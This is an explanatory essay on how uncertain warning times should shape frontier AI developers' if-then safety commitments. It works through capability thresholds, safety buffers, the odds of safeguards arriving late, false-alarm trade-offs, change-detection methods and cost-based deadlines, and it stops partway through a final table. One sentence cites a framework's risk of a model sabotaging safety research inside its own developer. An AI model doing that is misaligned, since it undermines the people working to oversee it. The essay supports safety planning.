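# How Uncertain Warning Times Should Shape If-Then Safety Commitments for AI

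## What is an if-then safety commitment, and what is a warning's lead time?

An if-then safety commitment is a developer's promise that, if a future AI model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer will either have specified safeguards in place or delay the model. A developer here is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The dangerous capabilities are ones that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

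In a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky explained how such commitments could work. He found them appealing partly because people could support them without agreeing on how near the danger is. People who expect dangerous models soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think such models are very far off can expect to pay for little more than testing. Companies don't have to pay for the safeguards on models that lack the capability. But a company that waits for a warning before it finishes its safeguards depends on the warning coming early enough, and the time between warning and danger varies and is hard to predict.

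### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a novice on making a biological or chemical weapon. A person with the right expertise could make some of these weapons on a fairly modest budget, but few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it this way. A model that could replace an expert adviser would weaken the protection that this scarcity provides.

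The commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, tests, safeguards and delay. The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the level of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In the example, a model reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of success. In his notes, Karnofsky roughly defines this person as someone with a college education but no deep expertise and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a substantial chance as more than 10 percent.

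Tests estimate how close a model is to the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group, but running it would be irresponsible. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use harmless materials. They can also have a human expert play a future model in a chat, note where participants most need help, and write automated questions that test a model on those steps. The cheapest method, and the most common in 2024, is to quiz the model on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on an easy quiz is probably far from the threshold, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model is close, because the quiz is easier than the real task.

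For that situation, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice. In one such test, the model would coach an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the capability under real conditions, but no remaining practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

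The safeguards in the example require the developer to offer the model only in forms from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who obtains them can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should delay, neither deploying nor even storing such a model. Karnofsky expected this to mean pausing development once warning signs appeared.

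Developers have since faced the situation in this example. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided, as a precaution, to treat as possibly over the biological threshold.

### Where the idea came from and how far it has spread

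METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea in 2023 with Karnofsky's help, under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic was the first company to publish one, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the company's commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build larger models outpaces its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

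A week after that first policy, METR wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR wanted clear procedures to ensure that responses "happen in time to contain risks", and it doubted whether anyone could yet build tests that caught the early signs of danger without constant false alarms. A false alarm is an alert that is not followed by the predicted danger within the relevant period.

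OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had one by mid-2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by then.

| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
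|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capability | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

Lawmakers have built on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds and safeguards, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept similar duties. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against established risk-management practice. Even a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored only 54 percent, triple the median.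 Companies also change their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July.

### A timeline from warning to danger

Five events mark the course of a warning that works:

1. A warning indicator reaches its alert threshold.
2. A test detects this.
3. The developer begins to respond.
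4. The safeguards are ready.
5. The danger arrives.

A warning indicator is a measurement, such as a score on a biology test, that people take as a sign of approaching danger. Its alert threshold is the value that triggers a response, and the developer sets it below the capability threshold. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes this as leaving a buffer, so that the "then" takes effect when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is plainly there.

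Lead time runs from the moment the indicator reaches its alert threshold to the arrival of the danger. Detection delay runs from that same moment until someone knows about it. Response time is what the developer then needs to decide on safeguards, build them and check that they work, and any pause between the test result and the start of work counts toward it. The safeguards are ready in time only if

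lead time ≥ detection delay + response time.

Suppose a model passes the alert threshold in January, the company learns of it two months later, and the safeguards take another seven months, so they are ready in October. If a model that could guide a novice appears the following January, the lead time was twelve months and the company had three months to spare. If it instead appears in July of the first year, the lead time was six months and the safeguards are three months late. The company must then hold the model back or rely on an interim measure, a quick and temporary protection such as blocking all answers on a topic. A standing safeguard, which a company keeps in place all the time, does not depend on the warning.

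Detection delay begins with the wait for the next test, which depends on the evaluation interval, the time or growth in capability that a developer allows between rounds of testing. If rounds are six months apart, a model that crosses the alert threshold just after one round can go unnoticed for almost that long. Running and interpreting the tests adds to the delay, and the most informative tests are often the slowest. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

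Response time is easy to underestimate because inventing a safeguard is only part of the work. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how the company made its models resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Staff had to build filters into the live product, keep them fast and cheap, decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and make sure partners who served the models on other platforms ran the same filters. Much of this needed help from people with other priorities.

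The safety buffer is the gap in capability between the alert threshold and the capability threshold. How much time it provides depends on the speed of progress. One common measure is effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with gains from better algorithms. If the buffer is a factor *b* in effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then the lead time before a model reaches the capability threshold is log *b* / log *g* years. A fourfold buffer gives twelve months when effective compute grows fourfold a year, and six months when it grows sixteenfold. Faster research can therefore halve a developer's warning time even if its policy stays the same. The calculation also assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, which may not be true of a dangerous skill.

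### Two kinds of danger

The last event on the timeline can be either a model inside the company reaching the capability threshold or someone being harmed. The same warning has a different lead time for each.

In the novice example, the capability exists as soon as training has produced it, but harm requires further steps. A person with bad intentions must get access to the model, through release or theft, and then obtain materials and do the work. Karnofsky's example allows about six months for this. Obstacles unrelated to AI may also prevent the harm. Karnofsky noted that tight enough controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, could make the weapon infeasible even with expert advice.

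The distinction matters because different safeguards have different deadlines. In its 2023 example of a model that raises the risk of biological weapons, METR wanted strong information security before anyone built the model, and monitoring and usage restrictions before anyone deployed it. A company that counted only the time until harm might think it had months to secure the model's weights, even though a thief could steal them as soon as the model was built.

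Sometimes the two dangers occur almost together. METR's example framework includes the risk that a model sabotages safety research inside the company that built it, which requires no release and no outside criminal. A capability can also emerge after release, when someone finds better prompts, adds tools or trains the model further. The public then has the capability as soon as it exists.

A company can also lengthen its own lead time by pausing, which postpones the day its models reach a capability threshold, but pausing does not let it postpone harm from a competitor's model.

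### The missing estimate

Karnofsky's criteria for choosing capability thresholds show why time is so often short. The threat should be plausible and severe, with, for example, a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage. The threshold should be clear enough to guide the design of tests. The safeguards should be hard to put in place, since a developer can adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as a risk looks somewhat plausible. Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge relatively soon. Because of the last two criteria, these commitments combine a long response time with a lead time that may be short.

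Yet developers who write down the "if" and the "then" seldom state how much time they expect between them. None of the nine elements in METR's comparison is an estimate of lead time or response time. The closest is the timing and frequency of tests, which affects only detection delay. The European Code requires signatories to act if risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable", but the measure does not quantify "soon". Some frameworks also leave the start of the interval undefined. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, without which nobody can identify the day an indicator reached the threshold.

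METR has drafted templates that show what a fuller statement could look like. In its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, METR asks a developer to publish early warning thresholds separately from its best estimate of how a truly hazardous model would score, along with a projected timeline for reaching each level of security. The 2025 example framework goes further, with a section for estimating when models will exceed the highest risk level already reached. For each type of risk, it leaves blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the developer's forecast.

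Filling in those blanks would be difficult. It may be unclear whether a model has passed a capability threshold, as Anthropic found when it could not tell whether its own models had definitively done so. A forecast of when a capability will arrive also has to be compared with detection delay and response time, which are uncertain too. But even rough figures would help a company see problems that a single date hides. Suppose a company needs nine months to detect a warning and finish its safeguards, and its median forecast is twelve months. If the forecast's 10th percentile is four months, the company is still accepting a one-in-ten chance of being at least five months late.

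## Why does the spread of lead times matter as well as the average?

A developer might expect a warning to come twelve months before the danger, on average, and need eight months to notice it and finish the safeguards. On average, that leaves four months to spare. But the actual lead time may be shorter than average, and the more widely lead times vary, the greater the chance that it will be less than eight months.

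### The chance of being late

If L is the lead time, D is the detection delay and R is the response time, the safeguards are in time when L ≥ D + R and late otherwise.

Fire engineers use the same kind of condition. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), a plan for a particle accelerator in a tunnel, requires that people can leave a section of the tunnel before a fire makes it unsurvivable. The time they need includes two minutes to detect the fire. In some of the failures the engineers studied, nothing detected the fire, no automatic protection started, and people no longer had enough time to leave. Cryptographers have a version called Mosca's inequality, described in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026). An organization must act if the years its data must stay secret, plus the years it needs to replace its encryption, exceed the years until a quantum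 computer can break that encryption.

Because L, D and R are all uncertain, the most a developer can do is keep the chance of missing the condition, P(L < D + R), acceptably small. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats any published deadline for replacing encryption as an implicit statement about this kind of chance. Likewise, a developer that sets an alert threshold accepts some chance of being late, even if it has never calculated that chance.

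The calculation is simple if the three times are independent and each roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The spare time, L − D − R, then follows a bell curve too. Its average is the average lead time minus the other two averages, and its variance is the sum of the three variances. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) To keep the chance of being late at or below a chosen level, a developer needs

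mean(L) ≥ mean(D) + mean(R) + z × √(var(L) + var(D) + var(R)).

The number z is 1.28 if the accepted chance of being late is 10 percent, 1.64 if it is 5 percent and 2.33 if it is 1 percent. How small that chance should be depends partly on the downsides of acting early.

In the opening example, suppose D + R has a mean of 8 months and a standard deviation of 2, and L has a mean of 12. If L also has a standard deviation of 2, the combined standard deviation is √(4 + 4), or 2.8 months. The four-month gap between the means is 1.4 times that, and the chance of being late is about 8 percent. If L instead has a standard deviation of 6, the combined standard deviation is √(36 + 4), or 6.3 months, and the chance of being late more than triples to about 26 percent, even though the averages are the same.

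A wider spread also lengthens the delay when safeguards are late. The average delay in those cases is 1.3 months with the narrow spread and 3.8 months with the wide one, so any interim measure has to last longer.

A developer with the wide spread could bring its risk of being late back to 8 percent by lowering its alert threshold until the average lead time was about 17 months, or by cutting detection and response from eight months to about three. Making detection and response more predictable would hardly help. Even if they took exactly eight months every time, the chance of being late would still be 25 percent, because the variance of the lead time is nine times that of the detection and response time.

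A wider spread has the opposite effect when the average lead time is too short: it makes the developer late less often. With a mean lead time of six months, the developer would be late 76 percent of the time with the narrow spread and 62 percent with the wide one. The wider spread helps only because it raises the chance of a long enough lead time, and the developer can't rely on that chance.

### The same problem in a warehouse

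Inventory managers have a well-developed version of this calculation. A shop orders more goods when its stock falls to a set level, the reorder point, and the remaining stock has to last until the delivery arrives. Both the delivery time and the demand in the meantime are uncertain. (Inventory researchers call the delivery time the "lead time", but it corresponds to D + R here, not to L.)

Chopra, Reinhardt and Dada (2003), in *The Effect of Lead Time Uncertainty On Safety Stocks*, give the standard formula:

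reorder point = μT + z × √(Tσ² + μ²s²).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of daily demand, and T and s are those of the delivery time. The shop expects to sell μT units while it waits. The rest is its safety stock, which protects it against a slow delivery or heavy demand.

In one of their examples, customers buy an average of 20 units a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and deliveries take an average of ten days, with a standard deviation of five. The shop expects to sell 200 units while it waits for a delivery. By the formula, it needs another 182 units in stock for a 95 percent chance of not running out. If every delivery took exactly ten days, it would need only 78 extra units.

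A developer's safety buffer is like the stock a shop has left when it reorders. AI progress uses up the buffer while the developer waits for its safeguards, just as customers use up the stock while the shop waits for its delivery.

However, the comparison understates the uncertainty AI developers face. The shop's formula treats each day's demand as unrelated to the day before, so busy and quiet days partly cancel out, and total demand over ten days has a standard deviation of 47 units. If demand were high every day or low every day, the standard deviation would be 150. AI progress is probably closer to the second case, because a better training method that speeds up research one month is likely to keep doing so the next.

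### From capability to time

A developer sets its safety buffer in terms of capability, but it needs the buffer to provide time. If B is the buffer in doublings of effective compute, and g is now the number of doublings per year, the earlier formula for lead time becomes L = B/g years. Even if B is exactly right, uncertainty about g makes L uncertain.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, or about 2.6 doublings. That buffer lasts more than 15 months at two doublings a year, but less than eight months at four. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase, and meant the buffer to cover both the growth between tests and the time needed to run them. If safeguards were still missing after that, it planned to pause training while it built them. Anthropic also acknowledged that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer, because methods for improving a model after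 its main training were developing quickly.

The average lead time is a misleading guide to how large a buffer should be. Suppose the buffer is fourfold, or two doublings, and growth is equally likely to be one doubling a year or three. At the average rate of two doublings a year, the buffer would last 12 months. But the buffer will last either 24 months or eight, and the average of those is 16. This average is above 12 because slow growth adds 12 months and fast growth removes only four. It is an example of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of B/g (the buffer divided by the growth rate) is always at least as large as B divided by the average of g. A developer that needs nine months might find either 12 or 16 reassuring, yet it has a 50% chance of being late. Greater uncertainty about growth can even raise the average lead time while making the shortest lead times shorter.

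Averages can also make a response look faster than it is. *Estimating horizontal movement performance of patient beds and the impact on emergency evacuation time* (2020) estimated how long hospital staff would need to move five bedridden patients to safety. A calculation from the average speed, distance and preparation time gave 999 seconds, but when these inputs varied, 76 percent of simulated evacuations took longer.

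A better method is to multiply the time the developer needs by a fast growth rate. Say it needs nine months, its median forecast is two doublings a year, and it sees a 5 percent chance of more than four. At the median rate, models advance by 1.5 doublings in nine months, so a buffer of that size (a factor of 2.8) would be too small half the time. At the fast rate, they advance by three doublings, so an eightfold buffer would be too small only 5 percent of the time. If the nine months are uncertain as well, the developer needs a buffer set at a high percentile of g × (D + R), the growth in capability while it is responding.

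Growth can also speed up partway through the buffer. A two-doubling buffer lasts twelve months at two doublings a year, but only nine if the rate doubles halfway through. AI that does AI research could cause this kind of acceleration. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company from the point when AI fully automates software engineering to the point when AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its main scenario, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. A developer that sized its buffer on today's growth rate, or even on a fairly pessimistic estimate of it, could run out of time in such a period.

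### When fast progress also affects the response

The variance formula above treats lead time and response time as unrelated, but fast progress may change both. It shortens L. It could lengthen R if the same staff have to test more models, fix more problems and support more products at once, or shorten R if better AI helps them build the safeguards.

To allow for this, a developer has to subtract 2ρ × sd(L) × sd(D + R) from the combined variance, where sd is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between L and D + R. A negative correlation means that short lead times tend to come with slow responses. In the example where both standard deviations are two months, a correlation of −0.5 raises the chance of being late from 8 to 12 percent, while a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 2 percent. With the wider spread of lead times, a correlation of −0.5 raises the chance from 26 to 29 percent,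 and a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 22 percent.

Inventory researchers have made a similar correction. *Sizing Inventory When Lead Time and Demand are Correlated* (Wang, Zinn and Croxton, 2010) notes that the standard calculations assume demand and delivery time are unrelated, and derives formulas for cases where they are related.

It isn't clear whether the correlation is positive or negative for AI developers. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but not as an estimate a regulator could rely on. AI may help more with some parts of a response than with others. It can write code for a filter quickly, but a laboratory trial with human participants still takes months, and negotiations with customers and partners may too. If these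 slow steps determine when the safeguards are ready, R will shrink much less than L.

The developer controls part of the correlation. Tests that come after every fourfold increase in effective compute arrive sooner when progress is fast, so D shrinks along with L. Tests on a fixed six-month schedule stay six months apart however fast progress is.

### Fat tails and unknown distributions

The normal distribution is convenient but can be badly wrong. *Loss Functions for Inventory Control* (2025) notes that most specialist references recommend it only when the standard deviation is no more than half the mean. A lead time with a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of 6 is at that limit. The normal distribution gives it a 2 percent chance of being negative, even though a lead time calculated as a buffer divided by a growth rate cannot be negative.

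Assuming that lead times follow a normal distribution can overstate or understate the chance of a short one. A normal distribution gives a 9 percent chance of a lead time under four months. A lognormal distribution, which can't go below zero and has a long tail of high values, gives a 2 percent chance with the same mean and standard deviation.

Long tails in the response time are more worrying. In the warehouse example, Chopra and colleagues assumed that most deliveries took about the usual time and a few took much longer. An exact calculation then gave a safety stock of 218 units instead of 182. They built on work by Eppen and Martin, who had warned that assuming a normal distribution could make the estimated chance of running out "egregiously in error".

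Building safeguards is partly a software project. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that cost overruns on IT projects follow a power law, in which most are small but a few are enormous. Managers who assume a normal distribution will severely underestimate the chance of a large overrun. The proposed explanation is that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so trouble in one can spread. The data cover cost rather than time, but a safeguard that has to work across several products and partners could be delayed in the same way.

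Suppose nine in ten safeguard projects take seven months and the tenth takes seventeen. The mean project time is eight months, with a standard deviation of three. If the mean lead time is 15 months, with a standard deviation of two, the normal formula gives a 3 percent chance of being late. The true chance is 8 percent, because a seventeen-month project will usually miss the deadline.

One solution is to use a larger z that works for a wider range of distributions. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015), a paper on running electricity grids, lists several sets of assumptions, from a known distribution to one where only the mean and variance are known. The table applies four of them to the spare time, L − D − R, in the running example, with a 5 percent limit on the chance of being late.

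| Assumption about the spare time | z | Mean lead time needed if sd(L) = 2 | Mean lead time needed if sd(L) = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 12.7 months | 18.4 months |
| One peak, symmetric | 2.11 | 14.0 months | 21.3 months |
| One peak | 2.81 | 15.9 months | 25.8 months |
| Any shape | 4.36 | 20.3 months | 35.6 months |

If the developer with the wide spread assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, it needs an average lead time of almost three years, about twice what the formula for a normal distribution gives. Few developers could expect that much warning. Even this rule is safe only if developers know the true mean and variance, which they can't learn reliably from a handful of past projects. With some power laws, the variance is infinite and the rule doesn't work.

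A rule based on percentiles avoids these problems. If the 10th percentile of the lead time is at least as long as the 90th percentile of D + R, the developer can be late only when the lead time falls below its 10th percentile or D + R exceeds its 90th. Each has a 10 percent chance, so the chance of being late is at most 20 percent, whatever the shapes of the distributions and however they are correlated. For a 5 percent limit, the developer would compare the 2.5th percentile of the lead time with the 97.5th percentile of D + R. METR's draft framework already calls for percentiles of the developer's forecast, and adding them for detection and response would make the comparison possible.

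### Which numbers can a developer estimate?

Detection delay is the easiest to estimate, because the developer sets the testing schedule. If tests run every six months and a model is equally likely to cross the alert threshold at any time between them, the average wait for the next test is three months. Records of past tests show how much time the testing adds. This estimate assumes that the tests bring out what a model can do. If they don't, the delay could be much longer.

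Response time is partly measurable. A developer that has built filters or tightened its security before knows how long that took, though a few projects give little evidence about the worst cases. For safeguards that still need a research breakthrough, any estimate of the time needed is a guess. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

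The lead time is the hardest to estimate. Researchers can measure past growth in effective compute, but future growth is uncertain, and so is the real size of the buffer. A developer may know that its alert threshold is a certain score on a biology test, but not how much more effective compute would produce a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) made some progress on this in small models by using an early internal sign of a skill to predict when the skill would appear in training. The skill appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which the sign did, and 39 of 40 forecast ranges contained the correct time. But the researchers already understood the internal precursors of these skills, and they did not establish that the method works for frontier models.

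Forecasts for AI as a whole are a poor substitute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how accurate its methods are. People with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Both problems make it hard to defend a standard deviation for L, let alone a full distribution. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to prepare for a range of futures, including short timelines, and note that plans made for difficult scenarios often work well in easier ones.

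When a plan depends on a guessed number, a developer can calculate how far off the guess could be before the plan fails. Gan does this for a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe while delaying AI progress by no more than a year. Without protection, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Reducing that risk enough would take at least 17 of the company's 30 months, even if all its computing power went to safety research and the research was as productive as Gan's main estimate. If safety research turned out to be less than 57 percent as productive as estimated, no division of the computing power could meet both limits. To use this result, the regulator needs good evidence that productivity is above that level, but it doesn't need to know the true value.

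## How early should the alarm be set when false alarms are costly?

A developer can get an earlier warning, and so reduce its chance of being late, by lowering its alert threshold. But a lower threshold produces more false alarms, and each one can start months of work on safeguards that aren't needed yet. The risk of being late that a developer should accept depends on how the harm of being early compares with the harm of being late.

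US tornado forecasters have moved in the opposite direction, trying harder since 2012 to avoid false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) that about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. That proportion has fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes that forecasters warn about and the lead time.

A lower threshold also usually widens the spread of lead times. The two-doubling buffer in the earlier example lasted 24 months or eight, depending on the speed of progress. A four-doubling buffer would last 48 months or 16, widening the gap from 16 months to 32. An earlier alarm also leaves more time for circumstances to change. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a study of alerts for drivers, notes that a very early alert is more likely to become a false alarm because the threat may disappear.

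### Hits and false alarms

Suppose that one model in ten is within a year of gaining a dangerous capability, and that these models average 70 on a biology test while the others average 50. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The hit rate is the share of models within a year of the capability that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other models that do.

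| Alert threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 2% | 29% |
| 60 | 84% | 16% | 63% |
| 50 | 98% | 50% | 82% |

The values in the last column are much higher than those in the column before it because harmless models are nine times as common. When a danger is rare, most alarms are false even if the test is good.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's hit rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a developer along the curve, so a developer who wants more hits without more false alarms needs a better test. The area under the curve measures how well a test separates the two groups, from 0.5 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. In this example it is 0.92.

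The best point on the curve depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, a threshold of 60 gives the lowest average loss. If it is 90 times as bad, the best threshold is between 48 and 49, and more than half of the harmless models set off an alert. Bank supervisors use similar loss functions to choose thresholds for warnings of financial crises.

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) compared these costs for volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, the researchers assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a $20 million loss. A missed eruption then costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. When they applied a forecasting model to past seismic data, savings were greatest at an intermediate threshold, because lower thresholds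 wasted money on false alarms and higher ones missed eruptions. A threshold below that level, chosen to miss fewer eruptions, still cut total costs by 36 percent.

At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, forecasts could have cut losses by about 90 percent despite 40 false alarms, according to one estimate. This estimate relies on a single eruption and assumes that people would have acted on the warnings. It also reflects how little disruption a false alarm causes at Ontake, since it only closes the trails and summit for a while. Earthquake alerts also work best when the response is brief and causes little disruption. A developer can likewise tolerate many false alarms if an alert only leads to more testing, but far fewer if it stops a product launch.

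A less accurate forecast can be more valuable. At the Bezymianny volcano in Russia, a model trained on other volcanoes had a lower area under the curve than a model tailored to Bezymianny (0.69 against 0.76), but it saved more money ($285 million against $265 million). This can happen because the area under the curve averages performance over every threshold, while the people responding to alerts use only one.

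### Detecting a change quickly

An ROC curve treats each test result separately, but a developer sees a series of results and can combine them. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. In the standard version (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*), measurements follow one known distribution until an unknown moment, and another known distribution afterward. The aim is to raise the alarm as soon as possible after the change while limiting false alarms.

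The simplest method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, raises the alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. It can be slow to catch small changes because it ignores earlier measurements. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, which E. S. Page developed, adds up the evidence:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)]).

Here xₙ is the latest measurement, and f₀ and f₁ are its probability densities before and after the change. The sum rises when xₙ fits f₁ better and falls when xₙ fits f₀ better, but it never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a chosen level.

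Suppose four test scores in a row are 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.1 standard deviations above their old average. None would trigger a control chart with a limit of three standard deviations. A CUSUM designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation subtracts 0.5 from each score and keeps a running total, which here is 0.7, 1.1, 2.0 and then 2.6. If the alarm is set at 2.5, it sounds at the fourth test.

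Albert Shiryaev's method starts with a probability distribution for when the change will happen. After each measurement, it updates the probability that the change has already occurred, and it raises the alarm when that probability is high enough. If the change is equally likely in every period until it happens, this method gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

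CUSUM doesn't need those starting probabilities, but its performance has to be judged by a different standard. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains that no method minimizes the expected delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore looked for the method with the shortest worst-case delay, given a minimum average time before a false alarm. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard.

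*On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) warns that trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays. For a shift of one standard deviation, making CUSUM's false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 measurements to the average delay, which is more than a year at one measurement a quarter. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the same reduction in false alarms adds about 460 measurements. A developer with few and noisy test results may therefore have to accept frequent false alarms.

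These methods have two further limits for AI. Developers rarely know in advance how scores will change as a new danger approaches. The methods also minimize only the detection delay and do not estimate the lead time.

### When tests miss the warning

Tests can also miss a capability that an AI system already has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. It ranks dangers on a single scale and gives the tests a sensitivity at each level. If the sensitivity is a constant k and an AI system is y levels above a threshold, the chance that the tests haven't yet shown that it passed the threshold is e^(−ky).

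In the first example, the scale has ten levels, the threshold is at level five, and AI systems become one level more dangerous each period. Tests with low sensitivity detect the crossing after 1.5 periods on average, and tests four times as sensitive detect it after 0.5. The less sensitive tests have a just under 10 percent chance of never detecting the crossing. That chance rises to 40 percent if testing becomes much weaker above level six, as it might if evaluators lack the resources to design harder tests. If the threshold is also moved up into the range where testing is weak, even tests that start out more sensitive have an over 80 percent chance of missing the crossing.

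The formula also shows how much a safety buffer helps. If the sensitivity is 0.5 per level and the alert threshold is two levels below the capability threshold, there is a 37 percent chance that a model reaches the capability threshold before any alert. A four-level buffer reduces that chance to 14 percent.

Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false positives, so lowering the threshold has no downside in their model. The model can show the benefits of an early alert, but not when an alert is too early. They also warn that a developer that tests only for the threshold itself may not see danger rising toward it, and may have too little time to prepare when an AI model crosses it.

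### When should the safeguards be ready?

Many AI alerts that look false may only be early. If capabilities keep rising, a model that passes the alert threshold without being dangerous will probably have a dangerous successor. The drawback of such an alert is that the developer puts safeguards in place before anyone needs them.

Let c_e be the cost of each month that the safeguards are early, including running them, turning away legitimate users and keeping staff from other work. Let c_l be the cost of each month that they are late, and t the number of months from the warning until they are ready. L is still the lead time.

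If the developer makes t slightly later, it saves money at the rate c_e if the danger hasn't arrived by then, and loses at the rate c_l if it has. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

c_e × P(L > t) > c_l × P(L ≤ t).

The best date is the one at which the two sides are equal. Since P(L > t) is 1 − P(L ≤ t), this gives

P(L ≤ t) = c_e / (c_e + c_l).

The right-hand side is the chance of being late that the developer should accept. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing how many will sell.

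Suppose each month that safeguards are late is 19 times as bad as each month they are early. The developer should then accept a 5 percent chance of being late. If the lead time is lognormal with a median of 12 months, the safeguards should be ready 12 × e^(−1.645σ) months after the warning, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the lead time. For the same median, the deadline is 7.3 months after the warning if σ = 0.3, but 2.7 months if σ = 0.9.

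If the safeguard takes four months to build, the developer with the narrow spread can wait 3.3 months after the warning before starting. The developer with the wide spread would have to start 1.3 months before the warning, so it needs an earlier warning as its trigger, or a standing safeguard. Any detection delay leaves both developers with less time. If the developer with the wide spread used the 7.3-month deadline by mistake, it would have a 29 percent chance of being late.

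Even with the right deadline, a wide spread means the safeguards are in place about 15 months too early on average, compared with five months for the narrow spread, and the total expected cost is more than two and a half times as high. An indicator that narrowed the spread this much would be worth about ten months of early costs to the developer.

Lowering the alert threshold might solve the problem. If it raised the median lead time to 18 months and left σ at 0.9, the deadline would be 4.1 months after the warning, just long enough to build the safeguard. But an earlier sign may be less closely connected to the danger. If σ rose to 1.2, the deadline would be only 2.5 months after the warning, leaving the developer less usable time than before the change.

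The table shows the deadline for other cost ratios, with the median still at 12 months.

| Cost of a late month ÷ cost of an early month | Accepted chance of being late | Deadline if σ = 0.3 | Deadline if σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 15.4 months | 25.6 months |
| 1 | 50% | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
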